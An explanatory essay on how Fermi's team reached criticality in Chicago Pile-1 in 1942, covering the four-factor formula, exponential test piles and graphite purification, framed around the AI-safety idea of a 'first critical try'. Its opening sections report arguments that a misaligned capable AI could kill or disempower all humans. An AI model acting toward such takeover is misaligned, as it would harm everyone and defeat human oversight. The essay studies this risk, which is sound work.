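# Criticality theory and the first nuclear reactor as a model for getting AI right on the first try

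## What is a "first critical try", and what happened in Chicago in 1942?

Chicago Pile-1 (CP-1) was the first nuclear reactor. A team under the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi built it in a squash court beneath the stands of an abandoned football field at the University of Chicago. On 2 December 1942 the team used it to produce the first controlled, self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Its builders called it a "pile" because it was a heap of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium set into them. The reactor had no cooling system or radiation shield and stood in the middle of a large city, but it behaved much as Fermi had predicted.

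Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cite the pile as an example of people crossing a dangerous threshold safely on the first attempt because they understood it in advance. The case interests them because they think AI developers may also face a threshold where failing the first time would leave no chance to try again.

### The first critical try in AI

In *AGI ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) lists 43 reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Much of the list rests on one claim about alignment, the task of getting an AI system to act as its makers intend. Yudkowsky argues that developers will at some point run a system capable enough to kill everyone on Earth if its alignment has failed. The first time they do so is the "first critical try". He counts it as a success if anyone survives.

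Before that point, developers can experiment on weaker systems and learn from their mistakes, because people survive them. A large enough mistake at the dangerous level would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from this inability to retry. People usually solve hard technical problems by failing many times, and he grants that with unlimited retries they would eventually solve this one too.

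In general, a first critical try is the first attempt at something where failure would be so severe that no second attempt follows. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, defines the critical moment for AI as the first point, if one ever comes, at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried, even if they never do.

Engineers can get a good deal of practice, including several tries at many of the parts, and still have only one try at the mission itself. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), illustrates this with Mars Observer, a space probe that NASA launched in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Its engineers had earlier probes to learn from, could test hardware in vacuum chambers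 and knew the relevant physics. The most likely cause of the loss was propellant vapor that leaked past a valve and collected in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness, which ground tests would not have reproduced faithfully.

Such projects do sometimes succeed. Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example and explains that people succeed by working first in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough to teach them what they need. A core part of the worry about AI is that developers cannot do this.

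CP-1 looks like a success of the same kind. Fermi's team had a theory of chain reactions, but they had also built about thirty smaller piles, and they took measurements on CP-1 every day as it grew. CP-1's value as a model for AI depends on how much of its success came from the theory, and on whether the developers of a very capable AI system would have whatever made CP-1 succeed.

### Two meanings of "critical"

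In the phrase "first critical try", "critical" means that failure is fatal, but reactor physicists call a reactor critical when its chain reaction just keeps itself going. *Criticality*, a glossary entry from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, applies the word when each fission releases enough neutrons to sustain the series of reactions. The US Department of Energy, in a guide to nuclear terms that confuse newcomers, describes a critical reactor as "perfectly stable". A power station's reactor is critical whenever it runs at a steady output, and it is good news when operators announce that a reactor has "gone critical".

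CP-1 was therefore a first try at criticality in the physicists' sense, but not a first critical try on the scale Yudkowsky has in mind. An accident might have been terrible for Chicago, but physicists elsewhere would have survived to learn from it.

### Fission and the chain reaction

An atom has a tiny, heavy nucleus with light electrons around it. Nagamiya (2026), in *The Atomic Bomb*, compares the atom to a baseball stadium. On that scale the nucleus is smaller than the ball, yet it holds more than 99% of the mass. The nucleus contains protons, which carry a positive electric charge, and neutrons, which carry none. It repels other positive particles but not neutrons, so even a slow neutron can get in.

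Every uranium nucleus has 92 protons, but the number of neutrons varies, and physicists call the variants isotopes. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and about 0.7% uranium-235. The number in each name is the total of protons and neutrons. Uranium-235 is the useful isotope because its nucleus may split into two lighter nuclei when a neutron strikes it, which is called fission. One common split produces barium, krypton and three neutrons. Other splits produce different fragments, and the average is about 2.5 neutrons per fission. Each fission releases roughly 200 million electronvolts, which Nagamiya puts at nearly a hundred million times the energy from burning one molecule of paper.

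The new neutrons make a chain reaction possible. They can strike other uranium-235 nuclei and split them, releasing more neutrons. The reaction continues as long as enough of these neutrons split more nuclei.

A plain lump of natural uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction, because its uranium-238 captures too many neutrons without splitting. In early 1940 it looked as if a chain reaction would require separating out the uranium-235, or at least raising its share, which is very hard because isotopes of one element behave identically in chemical reactions. Slowing the neutrons gets around this problem, as Reed (2020) explains in *Piles of piles*. Neutrons leave a fission at about 20 million meters per second. Once they have slowed to a couple of thousand meters per second, a uranium-235 nucleus is over 200 times more likely to undergo fission than a uranium-238 nucleus is to capture the neutron.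 Uranium-238 nuclei outnumber uranium-235 nuclei by only about 140 to 1, so a slow neutron in natural uranium is more likely to cause a fission than to be captured by uranium-238, by odds of roughly 1.4 to 1 or a little better.

A moderator is a material that slows neutrons through repeated collisions with its nuclei, without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many to work with natural uranium. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and graphite, a form of carbon, both work. The arrangement also matters. Fermi and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard proposed spacing lumps of uranium regularly through the graphite, so that a neutron could leave one lump, slow down among the carbon nuclei and reach the next lump at a useful speed.

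Impurities in the graphite or the uranium also absorb neutrons, and the margin was thin. In the original report on CP-1, Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, judged that obtaining very pure materials in very large amounts was probably the greatest single difficulty of the whole development. (The report dates from the war; the US government declassified it in 1951.)

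The builders also needed a brake, a material that absorbs neutrons strongly. They used cadmium, a metal, in strips that slid in and out of slots in the pile. Any one strip could stop the reaction from sustaining itself. In a newspaper article that the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) reprints, Fermi compared the pile to a rubbish heap in which burning scraps set light to their neighbors. In this comparison, the cadmium acts like a pipe of cold water running through the heap.

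### The multiplication factor

The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission rather than going to waste. Fermi's papers call it the reproduction factor. The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor*, a textbook chapter, defines it equivalently as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. A pile is subcritical when k is below 1, critical when k equals 1 and supercritical when k is above 1.

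A fission releases about 2.5 neutrons, and a steady reaction needs exactly one of them to cause the next fission. The pile can lose the other 1.5 or so and still sustain the reaction. The uranium-238, graphite, impurities and cadmium absorb some of these, and others escape through the surface. Pushing a cadmium strip further in increases the losses and lowers k. Making the pile bigger raises k, because a large pile has less surface for its volume and so loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The critical size is the size at which k reaches 1 for given materials and a given arrangement.

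Small differences in k compound from one generation to the next. Training material from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses k values of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 as examples. If a chain starts with 1,000 neutrons and no others enter from outside, those values give the following counts.

| Generation | k = 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
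| 2 | 810 | 1,000 | 1,210 |
| 3 | 729 | 1,000 | 1,331 |
| 10 | 349 | 1,000 | 2,594 |
| 50 | 5 | 1,000 | about 117,000 |

Even with all the cadmium out, Fermi estimated CP-1's k at about 1.0006, far below 1.1. At that value, 1,000 neutrons become about 1,001 in the next generation, and their number takes more than 1,150 generations to double. The doubling time depends on how long each generation lasts. In CP-1, the number doubled in about a minute.

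In a real pile, unlike in the table, uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron, which constantly adds a few new neutrons. The number of neutrons in a subcritical pile therefore settles at a steady level instead of falling to zero. That level rises as k approaches 1. Once k passes 1, the number keeps climbing.

### From Berlin to Chicago, 1938 to 1942

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr carried the news to the United States in January 1939. That month Fermi, who had just left Fascist Italy with his family, took up a post at Columbia University in New York. By March, groups in Paris and at Columbia had evidence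 that fission releases extra neutrons. Szilard, who had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, drafted a warning about German atomic bombs. Albert Einstein signed it, and it reached President Roosevelt in October 1939. The government at first provided only $6,000 for graphite, uranium and other supplies. Interest grew when physicists realized that a working pile would turn some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, a new element that could fuel a bomb and that chemists could separate from uranium by ordinary means. On 6 December 1941, the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the physicist Arthur Compton took charge of pile research. According to Reed, Compton soon set a target of a chain reaction by 1 October 1942, which the project missed by two months. Compton gathered the scattered groups in Chicago early in 1942, and by July they had learned enough from small test piles to choose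 a design for a full-size one. Compton had meant to build it outside the city, but according to the University of Chicago, construction there fell behind and he settled for the squash court. Work on CP-1 began on 16 November, in two twelve-hour shifts a day. By then the Army was already negotiating with the DuPont company to build plutonium plants on the same principle, which nobody had yet shown to work.

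The crew laid the 57th and last layer during the night of 1 December. The finished pile was a flattened ball of some 385 tons of graphite, about 40 tons of uranium oxide and just over 6 tons of uranium metal. The next morning most of the team gathered on a balcony at the north end of the court, while the physicist George Weil, on the floor below, drew out the last cadmium rod in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and leveled off. Shortly before lunch an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile because someone had set its trigger point too low. In the afternoon Weil pulled the cadmium rod out another foot, and this time the count kept rising. The reaction officially became self-sustaining at 3:36 p.m., though the main text of the U.S. Department of Energy history gives an older figure of 3:25. It reached about half a watt before a safety rod ended it at 3:53. Accounts differ on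 how long it lasted. The familiar figure of 28 minutes fits the older starting time, the official time leaves 17 minutes, and Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) gives only four and a half. On 12 December the team ran the pile at about 200 watts, but no higher, for fear of exposing people outside the building to too much radiation. They shut it down for good at the end of February 1943 and rebuilt it behind concrete in a forest preserve outside the city.

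## How does theory say when a chain reaction will sustain itself?

Whether a pile can sustain a chain reaction depends on its materials and its size, and if the materials are poor enough, no size is sufficient. In *Neutronic Reactor*, a patent filed in 1944, Fermi and Szilard (1955) point out that if k is below 1, or only just above it, even a pile containing all the uranium in the world would not sustain a reaction. They call enlarging a pile step by step without an accurate value of k "an expensive gamble with no assurance of success".

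Physicists therefore work out k in two steps. They first find infinite-lattice k, which describes an endless pile that no neutrons can escape. They then account for leakage to get effective k for a pile of a particular size. Fermi's team had a formula for each step, but both formulas needed values from experiments.

### One generation of neutrons

Most of CP-1 consisted of lumps of pressed uranium oxide, each weighing about 2.1 kilograms, spaced 21 centimeters apart in graphite. Suppose the uranium in an endless lattice of this kind absorbs 1,000 slow neutrons. Four factors determine how many it will absorb in the next generation.

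A little over half of the 1,000 absorptions cause a fission. Uranium-238 captures most of the other neutrons, and uranium-235 captures a few without splitting. Since each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons, the uranium produces about 1.3 new neutrons for each one it absorbs. Physicists call this number η (eta).

The new neutrons start out fast, and some hit a uranium-238 nucleus before they leave the lump. Only a fast enough neutron can split uranium-238. These extra fissions add a few percent to the total, so the fast-fission factor, ε (epsilon), is slightly above 1, typically 1.03 for such lattices. Multiplying the 1,000 absorptions by η and ε gives about 1,350 fast neutrons.

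Those neutrons then have to slow down, which takes about 100 collisions each in graphite. On the way they pass through energies, called resonances, at which uranium-238 readily captures neutrons. The fraction that get through without capture is p, the resonance escape probability. Fermi estimated that CP-1 produced about 113 neutrons for every 100 that slowed past the energy where the metal indium absorbs strongly, which lies below uranium's resonances. That makes p about 0.885, or slightly more, because a few of the missing neutrons leaked out of the reactor instead of being captured.

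The neutrons are now slow, and either the uranium or the graphite will absorb them. The share that the uranium absorbs is f, the thermal utilization ("thermal" because the temperature of the surroundings roughly sets the speed of these neutrons). Fermi's report gives f as 0.869 for this lattice.

| Stage | Factor | Neutrons |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium absorbs slow neutrons | | 1,000 |
| Fissions release fast neutrons | η × ε = 1.351 | 1,351 |
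| Neutrons slow down without capture | p = 0.885 | 1,196 |
| Uranium absorbs slow neutrons again | f = 0.869 | 1,039 |

The multiplication factor of the endless lattice is the product of the four, which gives the four-factor formula:

k = η × ε × p × f

Hayes (2017), in *Applications of Nuclear Physics*, uses the same four factors to explain CP-1 and adds two more for leakage.

The table shows how the formula works, but it does not predict k. Fermi's team had already measured k for this lattice as 1.039 in a small test pile, and the value of 1.351 for η × ε is the one that makes the product equal that measurement. Other estimates from the period give different values of k. In Fermi and Szilard's patent, about 72 slow neutrons entering the uranium produce 100 new fast ones, which puts η × ε at 1.39 and k at about 1.07. In 1939, Fermi, Szilard and the physicist Herbert Anderson estimated in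 *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium* that uranium produces "probably about 1.5" neutrons for each slow neutron it absorbs. Combined with the later values of p and f, that would make k about 1.15.

Although these disagreements are small for a young science, they matter because a chain reaction depends on how much k exceeds 1, which here was 0.039. An error of 4% in any one of the four factors is enough to eliminate that margin or double it, and the 1939 estimate was about 15% too high.

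### Why lumps work better than a uniform mixture

The simplest design would be uranium powder mixed evenly into the moderator. The earliest attempts used this design, with hydrogen compounds to slow the neutrons, and failed. A uniform mixture fails with graphite too. Fermi and Szilard put k for fine uranium oxide powder in graphite at about 0.785, even with perfectly pure materials, so each generation of neutrons would be more than a fifth smaller than the last. Lumps of the same oxide gave a k of about 1.04, even with the impure materials available.

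The difference comes almost entirely from p. Uranium-238 has many resonances, narrow energy bands in which it absorbs neutrons far more strongly than at energies just above or below. They run from a few electronvolts up to 10,000 or so. A neutron loses only a little energy each time it hits a carbon nucleus, so it is likely to land in several of these bands as it slows down. If it is in graphite when it lands in one, it usually hits another carbon nucleus and drops out of the band before it meets any uranium. In a fine powder, uranium is always close by, so the neutron is more likely to be absorbed.

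Gathering the uranium into lumps leaves wide stretches of graphite in which neutrons can slow down safely. The slow neutrons must then reach the uranium, and many can because graphite absorbs so few of them. Fermi's team measured a diffusion length of about 50 centimeters in their better graphite, more than twice the spacing between lumps. The diffusion length measures how far slow neutrons spread before the carbon absorbs them. Szilard (1943), in drafts for a patent, specified that slow neutrons should have a long range in the moderator compared with neutrons at the lower resonance energies. Graphite, heavy water and beryllium metal all meet this condition.

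Lumps also help because their outer layers shield the uranium inside. At the strongest resonances, uranium absorbs neutrons so readily that hardly any get past a thin layer at the surface. Szilard called this surface absorption. For a given quantity of uranium, it depends on the total surface area of the lumps, which halves if the diameter of every lump doubles. At weaker resonances, neutrons penetrate the whole lump. The loss there, which he called mass absorption, depends on the ratio of uranium to carbon and hardly at all on the size of the lumps. He noted that the lumps could be very small if mass absorption were the only kind.

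Lumps can also be too large. Fewer slow neutrons reach the middle of a large lump, because the uranium around it absorbs them first. If the lumps are also far apart, the neutrons spend longer in the graphite, which captures more of them. Both effects lower f. A designer therefore has to trade p against f, and Fermi and Szilard advise choosing a lattice in which resonance capture and the moderator remove roughly equal numbers of neutrons. The oxide lattice in CP-1 fits this rule closely, losing 155 neutrons to resonance capture and 157 to the graphite in the table above.

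Part of CP-1 used a less than optimal lattice because the team had little uranium metal. They cast the metal into six-pound lumps. Fermi knew that lumps of seven or eight pounds would have given a higher k, but the metal would then have filled a smaller part of the pile.

Even an ideal arrangement leaves little room for impurities. According to the patent, perfectly pure uranium oxide in perfectly pure graphite could reach a k of at most about 1.07, and pure uranium metal in graphite about 1.1. With heavy water as the moderator, the limit for the metal rises to about 1.3, but heavy water was scarce. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a Nuclear Pile* (Esposito and Pisanti, 2008) recounts that Fermi gave each element a "danger coefficient" to help the engineers judge their materials. An element lowers k by its coefficient times its weight as a fraction of the uranium's weight.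 Lithium's coefficient is 310, so one part in 10,000 lowers k by 0.031, a large part of the oxide lattice's margin. Even the nitrogen in the air inside the pile lowered k by about 1%.

### Leakage and critical size

As a pile grows, its volume increases faster than its surface, so a smaller share of its neutrons leaks out. If k for an infinite lattice is above 1, there must therefore be some size at which leakage exactly uses up the surplus neutrons.

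To find that size, physicists use diffusion theory, which treats neutrons as spreading from crowded regions into emptier ones. In a pile running at a steady level, neutron gains and losses must balance at every point. For each neutron that the materials absorb, fissions supply k new ones, so the surplus of k − 1 has to flow away toward the surface. This outflow depends on how the neutron density n at a point compares with the average close by, which the Laplacian ∇²n measures. For each neutron absorbed, the outflow is −L²∇²n/n, where L describes how far neutrons travel.

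In a sphere of radius R, the density is highest at the center and falls to zero at the surface. The curve that satisfies the balance is sin(πr/R)/r, where r is the distance from the center. For this curve −∇²n/n has the same value everywhere in the sphere, namely (π/R)². Reactor physicists call this value B², the buckling. So L²B² neutrons leak out for every one that the materials absorb, and the share that stay in the pile is 1/(1 + L²B²). The effective multiplication factor is therefore:

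effective k = k / (1 + L²B²), where B = π/R for a sphere

L is the migration length. Its square is one-sixth of the mean square distance from the fission that releases a neutron to the nucleus that absorbs it. For the oxide lattice, Fermi's team used an L² of 666 square centimeters, which makes L about 26 centimeters and the typical straight-line distance about 63 centimeters. Roughly half of L² comes from the distance neutrons travel while slowing down, and half from their wandering afterward. Hayes treats the two stages separately, with one probability that a fast neutron does not leak and another that a slow neutron does not.

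Setting effective k to 1 gives B² = (k − 1)/L², so the critical radius is:

R = πL / √(k − 1)

Fermi's report gives k and B² for three lattices that the team tested for CP-1. AGOT and Speer are brands of graphite, and AGOT is the purer of the two. The radii and volumes follow from B².

| Lattice | k | B² (millionths per cm²) | Critical radius | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxide in Speer graphite | 1.032 | 45 | 468 cm | 430 m³ |
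| Oxide in AGOT graphite | 1.039 | 59 | 409 cm | 287 m³ |
| Metal in AGOT graphite | 1.067 | 101.7 | 312 cm | 127 m³ |

Replacing oxide with metal raises k by less than 0.03 but cuts the volume by more than half. Changing only the brand of graphite raises k by 0.007 and cuts the volume by a third. For comparison, Szilard expected in his drafts that a sphere with about 500 tons of graphite would be large enough, and 287 cubic meters of graphite at the density he assumed would weigh about 460 tons. CP-1 combined several lattices and had an effective radius between those of the oxide and the metal.

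The formula also shows how much an error in k could have mattered. If k for the oxide lattice had been 1.01, the critical radius would have been about 8.1 meters and the pile would have needed nearly eight times as much material. If the builders had instead relied on the k of 1.15 that follows from the 1939 estimate, they would have expected a radius of about 2.07 meters and built a pile with an eighth of the necessary volume. It would have stayed well below critical, which would have been disappointing but not dangerous. Underestimating k is the dangerous mistake, because the pile then reaches criticality before its builders expect it.

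Diffusion theory also guided the pile's shape and the placement of its best materials. A sphere has the least surface for its volume, and a cube of the same lattice would need about 24% more material to become critical, so Fermi wanted CP-1 as nearly spherical as the bricks allowed. The effect of a piece of lattice on the whole pile is proportional to the square of the neutron density around it. Good material therefore has the most effect near the center, and the team put the uranium metal there. The metal made up only about an eighth of the uranium by weight, but Fermi calculated that the metal lattice had about 39% of the influence on the pile's average B².

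### What the team derived and what they measured

The four-factor formula is a way of counting neutrons that follows from the order of events in a generation, so nobody needed an experiment to establish it. The leakage formula needs more mathematics, but the relation B = π/R comes from the geometry of a sphere and would hold for any substance that spreads and multiplies in the same way.

Diffusion theory is an approximation that works poorly in some places, such as near a surface. The calculated neutron density reaches zero slightly beyond the pile's real edge, so Fermi's team used an effective size a little larger than the physical one. For a test pile 251 centimeters wide, they used 257. Such corrections are small in a pile several meters across.

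In 1942 nobody could calculate the numbers that went into the formulas, such as how readily a uranium or carbon nucleus absorbs a neutron, from first principles, let alone to within 1%. The best theory of fission came from Niels Bohr and the American physicist John Wheeler, who treated the nucleus as a drop of liquid that can stretch and split. Hayes notes that it explained the known facts well enough for physicists to trust its prediction that plutonium-239, which nobody had yet made, would undergo fission readily. But the reactor's design depended on the second decimal place, so predicting that a number would be high was of little use.

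Fermi measured resonance capture by putting spheres of compressed uranium oxide into graphite. To learn how strongly graphite absorbs slow neutrons, his group stacked graphite alone and recorded how far neutrons spread through it. They had to repeat this for each brand and for many separate batches, because absorption depended on traces of impurity left by the manufacturer, which no theory of the carbon nucleus could predict. The worst graphite in CP-1 absorbed roughly 40% more than the best.

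Some of the team's constants were still rough after CP-1 had run. Fermi estimated its power by assuming that each fission releases 2.2 neutrons, whereas the modern average is about 2.5. The patent gives an error of 10 to 15% for one way of calculating L². Neither uncertainty did much harm. The number of neutrons per fission affected the power estimate, but the team did not need it to find k from a test pile. An error in L² affects only k − 1, so if L² is wrong by 10%, a k of 1.039 is wrong by only about 0.004.

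The team could tolerate such rough constants because B² depends on the lattice and not on the size of the pile. They could measure it in a small pile with a neutron source at the bottom, from the rate at which the neutron density falls with height. The same value applies to a large pile with the same lumps, spacing and graphite. The four factors helped the team decide which lattices were worth trying, but once they had measured B² for a lattice, they could divide π by B to get its critical radius. For the oxide lattice this gives 409 centimeters, and the calculation doesn't require k, L or the four factors.

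## How many smaller piles came before the first reactor, and what did they measure?

Fermi's team measured B² in small test piles that they called exponential piles. Reed lists 29 of them, all built before CP-1. The team tested each batch of graphite for absorption in stacks of plain graphite, which they called sigma piles.

### How an exponential pile reveals k

Exponential pile 27 tested the oxide lattice that later filled most of CP-1. It was about 2.5 meters square and 3.1 meters high. Fifteen layers of graphite containing lumps of uranium oxide alternated with fifteen layers of solid graphite. Four capsules of radium and beryllium in the base gave off fast neutrons at a steady rate. Sheets of cadmium covered the top and sides so slow neutrons bouncing off the room's walls could not get back in and spoil the measurement.

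Neutrons from the source spread up the column, and their density falls with height. Well away from the source, it falls by the same fraction with every centimeter, and this exponential decay gives the pile its name. The decay length, b, is the height over which the density falls by a factor of e. If k for the lattice were 1, fissions would replace every neutron the materials absorbed, and the density would fall only because neutrons leaked out. The density falls more slowly than that if k is above 1 and faster if k is below 1.

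The formula comes from the same balance that gives the critical size, in which −∇²n/n equals B², or (k − 1)/L². In a square column of effective width a, the density at height x is proportional to cos(πy/a) × cos(πz/a) × e^(−x/b), where y and z are horizontal distances from the center. Each horizontal direction adds π²/a² to −∇²n/n, and the vertical direction subtracts 1/b². Therefore:

B² = 2π²/a² − 1/b²

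k = 1 + L²(2π²/a² − 1/b²)

To find b, the team put small indium foils into slots at several heights. Indium becomes radioactive when it absorbs neutrons, and half of this activity fades in 54 minutes, which left time to take a foil out and measure it with a Geiger counter. For pile 27, Fermi's report gives about 18,100 counts a minute for a foil near the middle and about 4,800 for one 84 centimeters higher, excluding the 80 or 90 counts a minute from uranium nuclei that split on their own. After small corrections for how close the foils were to the source and the top of the pile, b was 64.52 centimeters. The effective width was 256.9 centimeters and L² was 666 square centimeters.

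| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| 2π²/a² | 299.1 millionths per cm² |
| 1/b² | 240.2 millionths per cm² |
| B² (the difference) | 58.9 millionths per cm² |
| L² × B² | 0.039 |
| k | 1.039 |

If k had been exactly 1, the decay length b in this column would have been 57.8 centimeters. The evidence that the lattice could sustain a reaction was therefore a difference of less than 7 centimeters from that value. An error of 1% in b would have changed k by about 0.003. The correction for neutrons escaping through the top of the pile changed k by several thousandths, about as much as a change in the brand of graphite.

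This was still far more accurate than measuring each factor in the four-factor formula separately. Early measurements of single factors could be wrong by 20%, whereas an exponential pile measures their combined effect directly. The results were also repeatable. When the team needed the space for CP-1, they built an identical pile, number 28, in a handball court. Its decay length was 64.47 centimeters, within 0.1% of the first pile's.

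### Why nobody had to risk a runaway reaction to measure k

Pile 27 had an infinite-lattice k of 1.039, but its effective k was about 0.82, according to the leakage formula. Its volume was about 7% of the critical volume for that lattice, and about a fifth of its neutrons leaked out. A chain beginning with one source neutron averaged between five and six neutrons in total before it died out.

Making the column taller would not have made it critical, because at that width too many neutrons would still have leaked through the sides. An infinitely tall column of the same lattice would need to be about 5.8 meters wide to become critical.

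The team also had a large margin for error in their estimate of k. Pile 27 would have become critical only if k for its lattice had been about 1.26, well above even the 1.15 that the overoptimistic figures of 1939 imply. The physicists could therefore measure k safely without first knowing it accurately.

This worked because infinite-lattice k does not depend on the size of the pile. According to Henry Smyth's official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the physicists checked this by building piles of different sizes with the same type of lattice to see whether they would calculate the same k from each. Pile 11 appears to have been one of these tests. Reed reports that it had about twice the volume of pile 10, and that the two gave k values of 1.012 and 1.014.

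### From 0.87 to 1.07

The first results were discouraging. In about July 1941 the Columbia group built a graphite cube 8 feet on a side, with 7 tons of uranium oxide in iron containers, and larger versions followed in September and October. According to Smyth, Fermi reported a k of about 0.87 that autumn. Reed gives the same value for exponential pile 1, but dates it to the spring of 1942 because the report describing it is from that March. A pile with a k of 0.87 could not sustain a chain reaction at any size. The physicists agreed that they could raise k, but none could be certain of getting it above 1.

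They raised it mostly by removing things that absorbed neutrons.

| Exponential pile | Main feature | k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impure oxide in iron cans | 0.87 |
| 2 | Pressed lumps of oxide, without the cans | 0.918 |
| 9 | Highly purified oxide | 1.007 |
| 10 | A different oxide, UO₂ instead of U₃O₈ | 1.014 |
| 18 | UO₂ in Speer graphite | 1.032 |
| 21 | Some layers of uranium metal | 1.035 |
| 27 | UO₂ in AGOT graphite | 1.039 |
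| 29 | Uranium metal in the best AGOT graphite | 1.07 |

The iron cans in pile 1 had lowered k by a few percent, and impurities in the oxide by a few percent more. For pile 2, the team pressed the oxide into 2,160 solid lumps, which needed no cans, and heated them to drive out moisture. Pile 2 was the last exponential pile at Columbia before the group moved to Chicago.

The next improvement came from purer oxide. The commercial oxide available in 1941 contained 2 to 5% impurities. By May 1942 suppliers had brought this below 1%, and k reached about 0.98. Then the Mallinckrodt Chemical Works in St. Louis began purifying oxide with ether, a method that the National Bureau of Standards had tested. Pile 9 used this oxide in July and was the first to give a k above 1, which Smyth reports as 1.007. Esposito and Pisanti put this step in August and connect it with a k of 1.04, but that is closer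 to what the piles achieved in the autumn. The physicists expected a higher k than pile 9 gave. Compton had predicted on 1 July that pure oxide and graphite would give between 1.04 and 1.05 if they also removed the air from the pile.

Uranium metal arrived late and in small amounts, so the team tested it in "sandwich" piles, with a few layers of metal between layers of oxide. In pile 29 they replaced four oxide layers with metal and compared the readings with those from pile 28. Between the same two heights, the neutron density fell by a factor of 7.02 in the pile with only oxide and 6.22 in the sandwich. Since the rest of the column was the same, they could calculate the decay length in the metal layers alone, which was 71.1 centimeters. That gives a k of about 1.07. Reed has 1.09 for this pile, but the measurements in Fermi's report support the lower figure. Some of the improvement came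 from the graphite, because the team had also put their two best lots in the metal layers.

Other piles tested the design rather than the materials. A series in the autumn of 1942 used metal lumps from under 1 kilogram to almost 9 kilograms, spaced 8 or 12 inches apart, and showed that 8 inches was about the best spacing. Some piles had more to do with the plutonium reactors that would follow CP-1. In pile 24, the team put paraffin, which is rich in hydrogen, inside the lumps to estimate how much water cooling would lower k. The paraffin lowered it by 1.9%. Bismuth, which they were considering as a liquid coolant, would have lowered it by only 0.2 or 0.3%.

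According to Smyth, the general theory of slow-neutron chain reactions was almost completely understood by the end of 1941, but the numerical constants and the technology were still uncertain. Most of the rise in k over the following year came from better materials, which is consistent with his account.

### Finding graphite that was pure enough

Every pile was mostly graphite, and boron was the graphite's worst impurity. A boron atom absorbs slow neutrons about 240,000 times as readily as a carbon atom, so one boron atom per million carbon atoms raises the absorption by about a quarter.

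A sigma pile measures this absorption. (Sigma is physicists' symbol for the probability of a nuclear reaction.) In the version used for CP-1's materials, a neutron source sat in a graphite base about 5 feet square, with a narrow gap between the base and 15 layers of the graphite to be tested above it. The team measured the neutrons twice with indium foils, once with a sheet of cadmium in the gap and once without. Cadmium stops slow neutrons but lets most fast ones through, so the difference between the readings shows only the neutrons that were already slow when they crossed the gap. The physicists calculated the graphite's diffusion length from how quickly their number fell with height, after allowing for leakage through the sides. For most measurements they collected more than 20,000 counts, which kept the random error in each reading to about 0.7%.

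Szilard started looking for suitable graphite in July 1939, well before the government was paying for any. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) describes how he wrote to one manufacturer after another asking for their purest product. He wanted four tons just to measure how carbon absorbs neutrons, and apparently no American customer had ever ordered that much graphite of such purity. He also warned Fermi that they might have to favor heavy water until they had reliable information about carbon.

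The first measurement made graphite look better than it was. In April 1940, Anderson and Fermi found neutron absorption nearly 40% lower than the team found when it repeated the experiment in 1942. Their value was even slightly below the modern one for perfectly pure carbon, although they had used commercial graphite. Park and colleagues attribute the low value to errors in the experiment's design.

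A second puzzle came up in January 1941. Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at the National Carbon Company, had analyzed the light given off by a sample of Speer graphite and found 0.78 parts per million of boron. Fermi burned some of the same brand and found that the ash absorbed less than half as many neutrons as MacPherson's figure implied. Szilard suggested that much of the boron had escaped as vapor, leaving perhaps a third in the ash. MacPherson replied that, in theory, the loss should be small, and he saw no point in further work on it. Szilard was right that boron escapes, though scientists did not fully understand how until the 1950s. (German physicists ran into the same puzzle that month, and their army later gave up on graphite.) Szilard kept sending the manufacturers ideas for removing boron until National Carbon told him that the research would be a larger project than it wanted.

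The solution was a better raw material. Manufacturers make graphite by heating coke, a carbon-rich residue of oil or coal, and ordinary heating doesn't remove the boron. During the winter of 1941–42 the physicists Norman Hilberry and Samuel Allison visited the Speer company in Pennsylvania, which had found an unusually pure coke at the nearby Kendall refinery. They persuaded Speer to leave out some materials that improved the yield but added impurities. In May 1942 a pile with the new graphite gave a k of 0.995.

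Speer was too small to supply a full-size pile, so Hilberry and Szilard met the president of National Carbon in New York. Hilberry offered the company the highest priority rating in the war economy, and within a week the government had taken over its production. National Carbon raised the peak temperature of its furnaces from 2,400 to about 3,000 °C, doubled the heating time, and had its workers' clothes washed in boron-free soap. This process produced AGOT graphite. The Nuclear Museum credits MacPherson, who also worked on the process, with helping to develop a way to make graphite nearly free of boron.

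Park and colleagues calculate that about two-thirds of the improvement over National Carbon's ordinary graphite came from the Kendall coke and one-third from the extra heating. They conclude that the American success with graphite owed more to a lucky choice of raw material than to advances in theory. That seems right for the final step, but Szilard had already identified the impurity that mattered and pressed the companies about it for more than a year before they had any reason to care.

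They also found that the value everyone used for how readily carbon scatters neutrons was about a fifth too low, which made graphite seem to absorb roughly 20% more neutrons than it did. The error mattered little in Chicago because it affected every batch of graphite equally and so didn't change their ranking. The exponential piles then tested the finished lattice directly.

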